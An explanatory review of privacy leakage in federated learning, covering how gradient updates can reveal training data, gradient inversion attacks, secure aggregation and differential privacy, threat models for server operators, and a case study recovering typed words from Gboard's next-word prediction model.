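# Privacy leakage from federated learning updates: how real is the threat to deployed systems?

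## How federated training works and how an update can reveal its data

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that many participants hold, without any of them handing the data over. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends back an update, a list of numbers describing how the model should change. A server combines the updates, improves the shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones, which can include passwords and private messages, without logging it in a data centre. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard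 and Apple in its QuickType keyboard. Other developers have proposed versions in which the clients are organisations, such as hospitals that want a joint model for reading medical scans.

McMahan and colleagues argue that federated learning helps privacy because an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but the second depends on the model and the data. A footnote in the same paper gives a counterexample, in which a model takes as input a list of which words occur in a text, and the non-zero entries of the update show exactly which words the user entered. Researchers have therefore known that updates can leak data since federated learning was introduced, and later work has mostly studied how much they leak and under what conditions.

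### One training round

According to Avent and colleagues, a typical round starts with the server choosing clients. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program, then run the program on their local data to compute an update. The server collects the aggregate (sum or average) of these updates, and may stop waiting for slow devices once enough have reported. It then applies the aggregate to the shared model. On phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

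What the client sends depends on the algorithm. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer measures the model's error on some data with a loss function and then calculates the gradient. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the error changes with that parameter. Moving the parameters a small step against the gradient reduces the error.

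In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client $k$ computes a single gradient $g_k$ on its data at the current parameters $w_t$. The server averages the gradients and takes the step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of the step), $n_k$ is the number of records on client $k$, and $n$ is the total across clients.

In FedAvg (federated averaging), the client takes many gradient steps before it sends anything. It splits its $n_k$ records into batches of size $B$, takes one step per batch, and goes through its data $E$ times, for a total of $E n_k / B$ steps. A client with 600 records, batches of 10 and five passes takes 300 steps. It then sends its new parameters but keeps the 300 individual gradients on the device. The server can subtract the old parameters from the new ones to get the net change. FedSGD is the special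 case with one batch and one pass.

McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to save communication, and it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review by Google researchers, describes FedAvg and its variants as among the most popular algorithms in practice. Much of the attack literature assumes a simpler case. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) complain in *SoK*, a survey and re-evaluation of the attacks, that papers often have a client put all its private data into one batch and take one step, which gives the attacker a clean gradient.

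Deployments also differ in who the clients are. Cross-device federated learning runs on personal devices, potentially billions of them. The server does not track them individually, any one device will probably take part only once in a training task, and 5% or more of the devices in a round can be expected to fail or drop out. Cross-silo federated learning typically connects 2 to 100 organisations, each with a known identity, and the same organisation can take part in every round. Averaging over a thousand phones hides each client's contribution much better than averaging over three hospitals, and a hospital may send many updates computed from the same records. However, a hospital's update usually mixes data from many patients, while a phone's update tends to come from one person.

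### Why a gradient contains the data

The leak is easiest to see in a single linear unit, the basic component of a neural network. It multiplies an input $x$ by weights $w$, adds a bias $b$, and outputs $z = w \cdot x + b$. Write $s$ for the error signal, the rate at which the loss changes as $z$ changes. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = s\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = s.$$

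The weight gradient is the input multiplied by the error signal, and the bias gradient is the error signal itself. Suppose a client's only record is $x = (2, 5)$ and the error signal is 0.1. The client sends a weight gradient of $(0.2, 0.5)$ and a bias gradient of 0.1. Anyone who sees both can divide the first by the second to recover $(2, 5)$ exactly, without knowing the label, the loss function or the weights.

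Suppose the client also has a second record, $(4, 1)$, with an error signal of 0.3. On its own, this record would produce a weight gradient of $(1.2, 0.3)$ and a bias gradient of 0.3. The client sends the sums over both records, $(1.4, 0.8)$ and 0.4, and dividing the first by the second gives $(3.5, 2)$. This is a weighted average of the two records, with three quarters of the weight on the second because its error signal is three times as large. Sending the average gradient instead of the sum would give the same result, because the factor of two cancels in the division.

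In this second case, the attacker has three numbers but six unknowns (two coordinates and an error signal for each record), so they cannot solve for the individual records. A real layer has many units, each supplying a different mixture of the same records, which narrows the possibilities but generally doesn't determine the records. However, if a unit's error signal is zero for every record but one, its mixture contains only that record, and the division again recovers it exactly.

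Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, had already pointed out that shared gradients can leak local data to an honest-but-curious server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages it receives. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, credit them with proving that the input to a single neuron or linear layer can be recovered, and extend the proof to stacks of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. At a layer with a bias, dividing a unit's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives the layer's input. The attacker then uses the weights to work out the error signal one layer further back, divides again, and repeats this until reaching the original input. The proof covers a single input and requires at least one non-zero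 error signal in each layer.

Most image models, though, start with convolutions, which slide small filters across the picture, and have a fully connected layer only at the end. Division at that last layer recovers only the network's internal summary of the image.

Text is more exposed in one respect, because a language model commonly has a separate set of parameters for each word in its vocabulary. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) notes that some of these parameters have a non-zero gradient only when the user has typed the corresponding word. Adding more records does not obscure those words the way it obscured $(2, 5)$ and $(4, 1)$. An update computed from two messages still reveals the combined set of their words, though not the order.

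Labels can leak directly too. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed how to extract the correct label from the gradient of any classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss. For a single record, the error signal at the output is negative for the correct class and positive for all others, so its sign identifies the label.

### Searching for an input that fits

Where division fails, an attacker can search. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, published the method that most later work builds on, now usually called gradient inversion. The attacker has the model and a client's gradient $g^*$, and looks for an input $x$ and label $y$ that would have produced the same gradient:

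$$\hat{x}, \hat{y} = \arg\min_{x,\,y} \left\| \nabla_w L(x, y; w) - g^* \right\|^2$$

The search starts from random noise. The attacker runs the noise through the model as if it were training data, computes the resulting gradient, and measures its distance from $g^*$. The attacker then adjusts the fake data to shrink that distance while holding the model fixed, whereas ordinary training would adjust the model. The attacker repeats these steps, up to 1,200 times for images in the original experiments.

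Zhu and colleagues recovered handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces almost pixel for pixel. For text, they searched over the numerical vectors that stand for words and then looked up the nearest real word. With BERT, a language model, they had almost completely recovered three sentences from a conference web page after 30 iterations. They also recovered batches of up to eight images, but this took longer because a batch has no inherent order and the search can get stuck between equivalent arrangements.

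The conditions favored the attacker. The researchers computed the gradients themselves, from data they had chosen, and the models had random weights, as they would at the start of training. The search also needs the gradient to change smoothly as the input changes, so the researchers replaced their image network's standard activation function with a smoother one and removed the strides (the steps by which filters skip across an image).

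Geiping and colleagues set out to remove some of these props. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits a record, while its direction carries the information about content. So they matched directions, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and took the label $y$ as known:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(x, y; w),\, g^* \rangle}{\|\nabla_w L(x, y; w)\|\,\|g^*\|} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

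The last term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search towards images that look like photographs rather than static. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty.

The new method's advantage was in harder settings. The researchers scored reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures closeness to the original in decibels (higher is better). On the small untrained network from the 2019 paper, the older squared-distance search still did far better, scoring 46 decibels to the new method's 18. On a trained ResNet, a standard image architecture, the older search failed at 7 decibels, while the new method reached 14, enough for a rough but often recognisable likeness. The new method also recovered recognisable versions of larger photographs from ResNet-152, a much deeper trained network. Results varied a lot by image.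 Some reconstructions were clear, but a picture of a black swan leaked almost nothing.

The experiments also covered FedAvg, where the attacker has to repeat the client's local training steps on the fake data and compare the resulting net change in the model with the client's update. This requires knowing or guessing how the client trained. With one image on an untrained network, even 100 local steps did not spoil the reconstruction. With a single gradient averaged over 100 images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few were still recognisable. An average failure rate can therefore be misleading, because the few people whose images are recovered still lose their privacy.

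Both papers are more than six years old, but the objective has barely changed since, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). Tests in that paper suggest that attacks using this objective are unlikely to recover images from modern, well-tuned models when the server follows the protocol. Even a low matching error doesn't guarantee that the search has found the client's data, because two different inputs can produce nearly the same gradient, and the search can't tell which one the client had.

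### Three protections

In plain FedAvg, whoever runs the server can see every client's update, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*. Operators can add protections, three of which come up in almost every discussion of deployed systems.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates and hides the individual ones. *OLYMPIA* (2023), a framework for simulating such protocols, describes the core idea with two clients. One adds a random mask to its update, the other subtracts the same mask, and the masks cancel in the sum. Say the updates are 7 and 4, all arithmetic wraps around at 100, and the clients secretly agree on the mask 61. The first client sends 7 + 61 = 68. The second sends 4 − 61 = −57, which wraps around to 43. Each number looks random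 on its own, but they add up to 111, which wraps around to 11, the correct total. Real protocols give every pair of clients a mask and include a way to repair the sum when phones drop out. The server still learns whatever the sum contains. Bonawitz and colleagues note that in the typed-word example, it would learn that at least one user wrote a given word, but not which user.

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system releases. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data. A training procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

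$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection. To meet the limit these values set, the system clips each person's contribution to a maximum size and adds random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. If the server adds the noise, the finished model is protected, but the server may still see updates without noise. Clients can add the noise instead, but Daly and colleagues point out that each client's share is typically too small to protect its own update, so this approach also needs secure aggregation.

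A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that runs code in isolation from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which code it is running. A client can check that proof and then send its encrypted update to a program that only adds updates up. This avoids much of the computationally intensive cryptography but, as NIST notes, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Leakage from updates and leakage from the finished model

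According to the European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), personal data in a federated system can be on the clients' devices, in what they exchange during training, and in the resulting model. Gradient inversion exploits the exchange. The finished model is a separate risk, because neural networks can memorise parts of their training data. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* gives the example of GPT-2, an early large language model from which researchers extracted training text after training. Federated learning neither causes nor solves this problem, which someone could exploit without seeing any updates.

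The two risks call for different defences. NIST calls protection of the updates "input privacy" and protection of the trained model "output privacy". Secure aggregation and TEEs are used for input privacy. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains that differential privacy is the strongest known approach to output privacy. A system can have either one without the other, so even perfect secure aggregation does not stop a model from memorising a phone number.

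The two are harder to separate during training, because the server sends out a new copy of the shared model every round. A client that receives two consecutive copies can subtract one from the other. Under plain averaging, the difference is the aggregate of that round's updates, and the client can remove its own contribution if it knows how much weight the server gave it.

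## Who could see an update, and what the attacks assume

To invert an update, an attacker needs both the update and the model the client trained. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, sorts possible attackers by what they can access: a client device, the server, the models engineers receive during development, or the finished model. It also separates attackers who can only read what passes through a machine from those who can tamper with the training.

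### The server operator

The operator can see the most, because its server receives messages from clients in every round. How much it can read depends on the system's design, and Google and Apple have published the most detailed descriptions of theirs.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones. The server invited a few hundred phones to each round, which took two to three minutes for a model in the Gboard keyboard. Aggregator programs added up the updates in memory as they arrived. The system wrote nothing about a round to disk until the total was complete, so there was no log of individual updates to steal. Secure aggregation, which was optional, limited the server to sums over groups of phones, and engineers set the minimum group size for each task. When it was off, each phone's update was briefly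 readable in the server's memory. Google has since changed what its servers receive.

In *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) report that Apple's system stores individual updates for a while. They acknowledge that this raises the risk from attacks inside the data centre and describe several precautions. The phone adds noise to its update and encrypts it with a key specific to that training round. An aggregation service receives the encrypted updates in random order, holds the decryption key only briefly, and decrypts and sums the updates in memory. This hides updates from someone who copies the database, but Apple's own program still handles each noised update in readable form.

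Google and Apple both describe measures that make it harder for them to tell whose update they have, but users rely on them to handle the data as described. Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so a phone proves that it is a genuine device without the user logging in. Apple strips device identifiers and network addresses from what it logs. Suliman, Leith and Halimi, in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, checked what Gboard sends by intercepting traffic from a phone they controlled. Diagnostic reports about training runs carried the phone's Android ID, a timestamp and a run number. A separate request, which the server answers by assigning the phone to a training population, carried a token derived from the user's Google account. Google could therefore have established whether a particular person's phone had taken part in training, and could have assigned populations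 person by person. The researchers did not show that Google did either.

When the clients are organisations, the operator normally knows which one sent each update. However, knowing which hospital sent an update does not identify a patient, so identification would depend on what the attacker can reconstruct from the update.

### Insiders and intruders

An employee or a hacker inside the operator's systems sees at most what the operator could see. Daly and colleagues define the honest-but-curious server as someone who can store and analyse everything the server receives but cannot write and deploy new code, a definition that fits such an insider. In Google's 2019 design, this attacker would have to read an aggregator's memory during a round, which secure aggregation protects against.

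Engineers who build the models normally have less access. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) explains that engineers with the right permissions may open the saved model after each round's aggregation. By comparing successive copies, they would get the aggregate update but no single phone's update. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes a newer Google design, recommends that data scientists and data-centre operators be different people.

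An insider who can change the code is much more dangerous. Google's 2019 system accepted a training task only if it came from auditable, peer-reviewed code. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) points out that two or three employees can generally approve a change to a company's code, so a few colluding colleagues might be able to get a malicious change approved. The paper presents this as a plausible scenario, not a documented case.

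### Other clients and eavesdroppers

Clients receive the shared model but never each other's individual updates. A hospital that joins every round can easily work out the aggregate update by comparing consecutive copies of the model, but this is hard for a phone that joins once. If only two hospitals train together, either can subtract its own contribution to get the other's update. A phone that does the same gets a mixture of updates from hundreds of other phones.

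Attack papers, including *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), often mention eavesdroppers as well. Google and Apple encrypt the connection between phone and server, so someone listening on the network might learn that a phone contacted a training service but could not read the update. Suliman and colleagues could read Gboard's traffic because they had first taken full control of the phone. An attacker with that much control over a victim's phone could usually read the private data directly.

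### Outside suppliers

Organisations that train a model together may not want any one of them to run the server. According to *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2024), they typically use a third party, which is acceptable because it receives only model weights. The survey also recommends extra encryption to stop the third party from reverse-engineering those weights. Without that encryption, the third party can see everything that any other server operator could.

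App developers can also use a ready-made training service. *Project Florida* (2023) describes one that checks devices' integrity and supports secure aggregation. Suliman and colleagues worry that the developers who supply the models may not be trustworthy, even if the service is. A developer may receive only aggregates or a finished model, but still chooses the model's architecture, which affects how much an update leaks.

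| Observer | What it can read | How often | Can it link an update to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server operator without secure aggregation | Each client's update | Every round | Possibly, using device or account identifiers |
| Server operator with secure aggregation | The sum for a group | Every round | It may know who took part, but not who contributed what |
| Insider or intruder who can read server data | Up to everything the operator can read | While access lasts | Only with access to identifiers too |
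| Model engineer | The aggregate, from successive models | Each round of the engineer's own tasks | Not from the aggregate alone |
| Another client | The shared model, and the aggregate if it has consecutive copies | Rounds it joins | Rarely among phones; in a small federation it may identify the organisation |
| Network eavesdropper | Encrypted traffic | When a client connects | It may see a network address, but no update |
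| Outside company running the server | The same as the server operator | Every round | It usually knows the organisation or device |
| Outside supplier of the model | Aggregates or the finished model, depending on the service | Depends on the service | Not from the aggregate alone |

### What else the attacks assume

Access to an individual update is often not enough for an attack to succeed. Huang and colleagues found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. Du and colleagues rank such assumptions by how easily a real attacker could meet them. *More than Enough is Too Much*, by Wang, Hugh and Li, compares them with production practice. Published descriptions of running systems suggest that operators meet some of these assumptions more easily than critics of the attacks think.

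The most common assumption is that the client takes one local step. After $\tau$ plain gradient steps with learning rate $\eta$, the client's net change is

$$\Delta = -\eta\,\bigl[g(w_0) + g(w_1) + \dots + g(w_{\tau-1})\bigr],$$

where $g(w_i)$ is the gradient at step $i$. With one step, dividing by $-\eta$ gives the gradient. With more steps, it gives a sum of gradients, and the client computed all but one of them at parameter values that never left the device. Wang and colleagues add that common refinements such as momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, make the conversion still less accurate. Google's 2019 system mainly used FedAvg, with its several local steps. Even so, *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) and *No More Guessing* (2026) both assume a single step. An operator could make this assumption true by choosing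 FedSGD, which is a legitimate training method, at the cost of many more rounds.

Attacking a FedAvg update directly requires knowing the client's batch size, number of passes over the data and learning rate. Du and colleagues consider these details typically unavailable to the server, but an operator like Google would know most of what it needs. In Google's design, the server sends each phone a plan that includes how to batch the data and how many passes to make, and the engineers configure the learning rate.

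Small batches are harder for an operator to arrange because the amount of data depends on the client. The Gboard model in Bonawitz and colleagues' paper processed 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users, an average of 400 each. That average is far more than the handful of records in many demonstrations, but some users will fall well below it.

Many attacks also need an untrained model. Wang and colleagues found that the code for the original 2019 attack and several successors also set the starting weights across a wider range than the software's default, which made the gradients more informative. With default starting weights, the recovered image was noisy, and with a trained model it was hardly recognisable. Operators that train from scratch have an untrained model in the first rounds, but many operators start from a pre-trained one.

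Assuming the attacker knows the labels is more generous to the attacker. In a keyboard model, the label is the next word the user typed, so an attacker who knew the labels would already have the private text. For images, an attacker can sometimes infer labels from the update, but Wang and colleagues expect the inference to be less accurate when many of a client's records share a label, as they often do in practice. Valadi and colleagues give the attacker all the labels, so the attack failures they report are more convincing.

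Some image attacks use statistics from batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance in the current batch. Du and colleagues note that clients need not upload these statistics, so whether an operator has them is a design choice. But Valadi and colleagues show that the server can recover the exact batch statistics if clients return the running averages that the model keeps. By default, each new average is 90% the old average and 10% the current batch's value. If the server sent out a mean of 2.0 and received 2.3 after one step, the batch mean was $(2.3 - 0.9 \times 2.0)/0.1 = 5$.

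Finally, some attackers need data similar to the client's. *GUIDE* (2025), which uses denoising models to improve reconstructions, assumes that the server can find a suitable public dataset. That assumption is often reasonable because the operator chose the task. Google's engineers, for example, tested keyboard models on stand-in data such as Wikipedia text. But encyclopaedia articles are a poor match for private messages, and Valadi and colleagues caution that the server in a privacy-sensitive federation may have no data similar to the clients'.

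### The dispute over the honest-but-curious server

Researchers disagree about whether to assume that the server follows the protocol. Valadi and colleagues defend the assumption, arguing that most deployed systems rely on it and that the main worry in practice is leakage when everyone behaves correctly. *TIGER* (2026), which presents an attack on text models, also calls this honest-but-curious setting more realistic, and notes that clients may detect tampering if they can audit the model. Du and colleagues say that assuming a malicious server is excessive because clients could easily spot its behaviour.

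Critics reply that this assumes away the problem federated learning was supposed to solve. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) argue that keeping data on the device is meant to stop exactly this attacker, an untrustworthy company or its rogue employees. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing Doubt*, call malicious servers and clients realistic and far more damaging to privacy. Suliman and colleagues list what users must take on trust, including that the server selects enough genuine participants and that nobody designed the model to leak. They ask why users who trust the operator that far shouldn't send it their raw data, to be held only in memory and deleted after training.

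The assumption of an honest-but-curious server is most plausible when the operator has something to lose. Tampering requires someone to write and deploy an attack, which creates evidence and may need accomplices, while reading updates requires only access. The argument that clients would detect tampering is weaker, at least for phones. Boenisch and colleagues (2023) point out that the client software is often proprietary, and that a phone receives the model too rarely to distinguish altered weights from the results of ordinary training. A hospital that receives the model every round and has technical staff is better placed to notice.

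Deployed systems rest on this assumption, but that does not show that operators will honour it. Daly and colleagues, who work at Google, describe secure aggregation as protection against an honest-but-curious server, and say that robust defences against fake clients remain an open problem. A server could surround one real phone with clients it controls, then subtract their known contributions from the sum. Boenisch and colleagues note that Google researchers had placed 189 of their own devices in Gboard's live training for a research project, which shows that an operator can add clients it controls.

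Critics also go too far when they equate sending updates with sending raw data, because many attempts to reconstruct images from updates fail. An intruder who broke into a server could read raw messages immediately, but would have to reconstruct them if the server held only updates. Kairouz and colleagues call this kind of layered protection "privacy in depth", meaning that users should lose as little as possible when one safeguard fails. The benefit is smaller for text, where an update can directly reveal which words someone typed.

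Suliman and colleagues concede that protecting users from an actively malicious service is probably hopeless, and want systems to require less trust. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. The honest-but-curious model suits questions about data breaches and snooping employees. It doesn't cover an operator that decides to cheat, so a failed attack under this model gives users only limited reassurance. A successful attack is especially worrying because it requires only read access.

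The term is also used loosely. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies it to a server that chooses an architecture with extra trainable components that make clients' data easier to recover. The paper argues that these components also improve the model, so an ordinary operator might adopt them. That is possible, but an operator could also choose them because they leak data, and clients could not tell which motive it had.

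### Four grades of evidence

Demonstrations of leakage differ in how closely they resemble an attack on a real person. Four grades, from weakest to strongest as evidence of actual harm, keep them apart:

1. A simulated update on a research model. Researchers choose the data, compute the update themselves and attack a model that no product uses. This can establish that a leak is possible and which conditions affect it. The early image attacks belong here.
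2. A simulated update on a deployed model. The model comes from a real product, as in the attack on Gboard, but researchers still create the update. This tests the product's architecture, though the operator may receive updates in a different form.
3. A live update. A real client in a running deployment sends the update, and someone recovers private data from it. The attack then has to overcome whatever batch sizes, noise and aggregation the system really uses. The client may be a volunteer or a test device.
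4. A recorded exposure of a real person's data. Documents or other evidence show that someone used an update to obtain private information about an actual participant, outside a consensual test.

*GUIDE* points out that clients cannot detect a server that follows the protocol and analyses their updates in private. A lack of recorded exposures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an attack that leaves traces.

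## Recovering typed words from the Gboard keyboard model

One of the models Google trains through Gboard suggests the next word as someone types. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) tested how much of a user's text a server could recover from one phone's update to that model. The researchers used the deployed model but simulated the updates. They assumed an honest-but-curious server and no secure aggregation.

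An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Gradient Information From Google GBoard NWP LSTM Is Sufficient to Reconstruct Words*, explains how they got the model. They took full control of a Google Pixel 2 phone and copied the model and its dictionary from Gboard's private storage. The file format only allowed them to run the model, so they rebuilt it in software that could also train it and checked that both versions gave the same outputs.

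The model has a vocabulary of 9,502 words. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward from earlier items. It converts each word into 96 numbers, passes them through a layer of 670 units, and reduces the result to another 96 numbers, $h$. From these it calculates a score for every word in the dictionary:

$$z = Wh + b$$

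The bias $b$ contains one number per dictionary word, which the model adds to that word's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The layer sizes match the design Google researchers published in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018), but that paper's formula leaves out the bias, where the typed words were easiest to read.

### Reading words from the sign of the gradient

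During training, the model predicts the next word at each position in the user's text, and the word the user actually typed serves as the correct answer. The loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct word. Write $p_t(k)$ for the probability it gave to dictionary word $k$ at position $t$. The derivative of the loss with respect to that word's score is $p_t(k) - 1$ if the user typed $k$ there, and $p_t(k)$ if the user typed something else. The bias is simply added to the score, so it has the same derivative. Summing over all positions gives

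$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = \sum_t p_t(k) - c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the number of times the user typed word $k$.

If the user never typed the word, $c_k$ is zero and the gradient is a sum of positive probabilities, so it is positive. If the user did type it, the gradient is usually negative, because the model's probabilities for the word rarely add up to more than $c_k$, the number of times it occurs. An attacker can therefore list the typed words by finding the negative entries. The same sign rule reveals the label in an image classifier.

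In the researchers' example, a client's only text is "learning online is not so private". They trained the model on it for one step with a learning rate of 0.001. Of the 9,502 bias gradients, exactly six were negative, and they belonged to the six words in the sentence:

| Word | Gradient for its bias | Resulting change in its bias |
|---|---|---|
| learning | −0.9952 | +0.000995 |
| online | −0.9942 | +0.000994 |
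| is | −0.9979 | +0.000998 |
| not | −0.9941 | +0.000994 |
| so | −0.9966 | +0.000997 |
| private | −0.9952 | +0.000995 |

The gradient for "private" is 0.005 − 1 = −0.995, because the model's probabilities for the word added up to about 0.005 across the sentence and the user typed it once.

The signs in the last column are the opposite of those in the paper. The paper's table labels the values as new parameters minus old ones but prints them as negative. Under its update rule, the client subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, so a negative gradient makes the bias rise and the difference should be positive. The printed values are the learning rate times the gradient. The mistake doesn't weaken the attack, but an attacker who subtracts the old biases from the new ones should look for increases.

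The formula also shows why several local steps don't defeat the attack. The bias for a word absent from the client's text has a positive gradient at every step, so ordinary gradient descent keeps lowering it. If a bias has risen and nobody has added noise, the word must have been in the text.

The attack can still miss words. Suppose a user types 1,000 words, including "the" 30 times, and the model gives "the" an average probability of 4%. The gradient for "the" is then (1,000 × 0.04) − 30 = +10, so "the" looks like a word the user never typed. The attack also misses any word the model did not have to predict. In the earlier paper's example, "this online learning is not so private", the gradient revealed every word except the first.

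### Putting the words in order

The attacker can tell from the signs which words the user typed, but not their order. To recover the order, the attacker queries the updated model, which is more likely to reproduce the user's sentences after training on them. The attacker enters a start-of-sentence marker and one recovered word, and looks at the model's probabilities for the next word. The attacker then sets the probabilities of all words that the first attack did not recover to zero, and picks the most likely remaining word. The attacker repeats this step to build a whole sentence.

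The attacker does this once for each recovered word, which produces far more sentences than the user typed. To pick out the real ones, the attacker compares the model before and after training, hence the paper's title. The comparison uses log-perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a sentence more probable:

$$P_\theta(x) = -\sum_i \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(x_i \mid \text{earlier words})$$

With $\theta_0$ for the old model and $\theta_1$ for the updated one, each candidate's score is its relative drop in log-perplexity:

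$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x) - P_{\theta_1}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

Suppose one candidate falls from 20 to 12, a score of 0.4, while a stock phrase falls from 8 to 7.6, a score of 0.05. The stock phrase is more probable under the new model, but it was already probable before training on the user's data, so the first candidate is more likely to come from the user. The attacker ranks all the candidates by score and keeps as many as the client had sentences. The server may know that number if it weights clients by how much data they have.

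A single training step at a learning rate of 0.001 barely changes the model, which makes this comparison difficult. The researchers found that the attacker can exaggerate the change by adding a multiple $s$ of it to the updated model. When the client has taken one step with gradient $g$ and learning rate $\eta$,

$$\theta_1 + s(\theta_1 - \theta_0) = \theta_0 - \eta(1+s)\,g,$$

which is the model that a step $1+s$ times as large would have produced. With this adjustment, they sometimes recovered good sentences from a single step.

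### Test results

The researchers took four-word sentences from a collection of American text messages and simulated clients with 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 sentences each. Every client started from the model in the app and used a learning rate of 0.001. Clients trained for between one and 1,000 passes over their data, either with all the sentences in one batch or in batches of 32.

The paper measures word recovery with the F1 score, which combines the share of recovered words that are correct with the share of typed words recovered. It plots the scores but doesn't list their values. The score was high after one training pass and stayed high with more, and batch size and the number of sentences changed it little. It could not reach the maximum of one because some typed words were not in Gboard's dictionary.

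Each reconstructed sentence received a similarity score from 0 to 100, based on how many word-level edits would turn it into the original. Reconstructions improved as training increased from 50 passes to 100 and then 1,000, because the model fitted the client's sentences more closely.

The earlier paper gives exact figures for word recovery from a single gradient, using both text messages and tweets:

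| Messages | Words recovered, 1 message per batch | Words recovered, 48 messages per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages, 4 words | 98.5% | 91.8% |
| Text messages, 8 words | 97.7% | 85.8% |
| Tweets, 4 words | 94.7% | 90.7% |
| Tweets, 8 words | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Tweets, 10 or more words | 93.5% | 88.5% |

Accuracy declines somewhat with larger batches in Suliman and Leith's figures, although they concluded that it does not. Even the worst result exposes most of the words. Some results for 48 messages rest on only a few batches, such as three for the four-word text messages. The researchers also spell-checked the messages first so that misspelled words would match the dictionary, which raised the scores.

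That paper recovered word order by trying every possible order of the recovered words and keeping the one whose gradient was closest to the client's. This perfectly reconstructed 78.7% of 155 four-word text messages and 54.2% of 249 four-word tweets, ignoring punctuation. These percentages apply only when an update contains a single short message. Four words have 24 possible orders, but eight have 40,320, so the method quickly becomes impractical. The later method of querying the updated model avoids this problem.

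The researchers also tried the search method from the original 2019 gradient inversion paper on the Gboard model. After 1,000 iterations, it reconstructed "how are you" as "how are venue". Given two sentences, it reconstructed "how are you doing" as "how are sure cow". The failure of one general-purpose attack is weak evidence that a text model is safe, because a much simpler calculation can work on the same update.

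### Adding noise on the phone

The researchers next tested whether a phone could hide the typed words by adding random noise before sending the update. The phone added the noise either at every training step or once, to the finished update.

Noise makes some biases rise by chance, so the attack also returns words the user never typed. With 256 sentences, 1,000 passes and per-step noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, it returned about 600 words, of which about 300 were real. But the biases changed much more for real words than for false ones, so discarding small changes removed most of the errors. With this filter, word recovery was close to the noise-free result even when the per-step noise was 0.1. Noise at that level also had no meaningful effect on sentence reconstruction after 100 passes.

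Adding noise once, to the finished update, worked better than adding it at each step. At a standard deviation of 0.01 or more, it sharply reduced word recovery, even with the filter. But the two results are closer than they look, because the client multiplies per-step noise by the learning rate, and noise from different steps partly cancels. Over the 8,000 steps in 1,000 passes, per-step noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds up to a standard deviation of only about 0.009 in the finished update (the researchers' own conversion gives 0.018).

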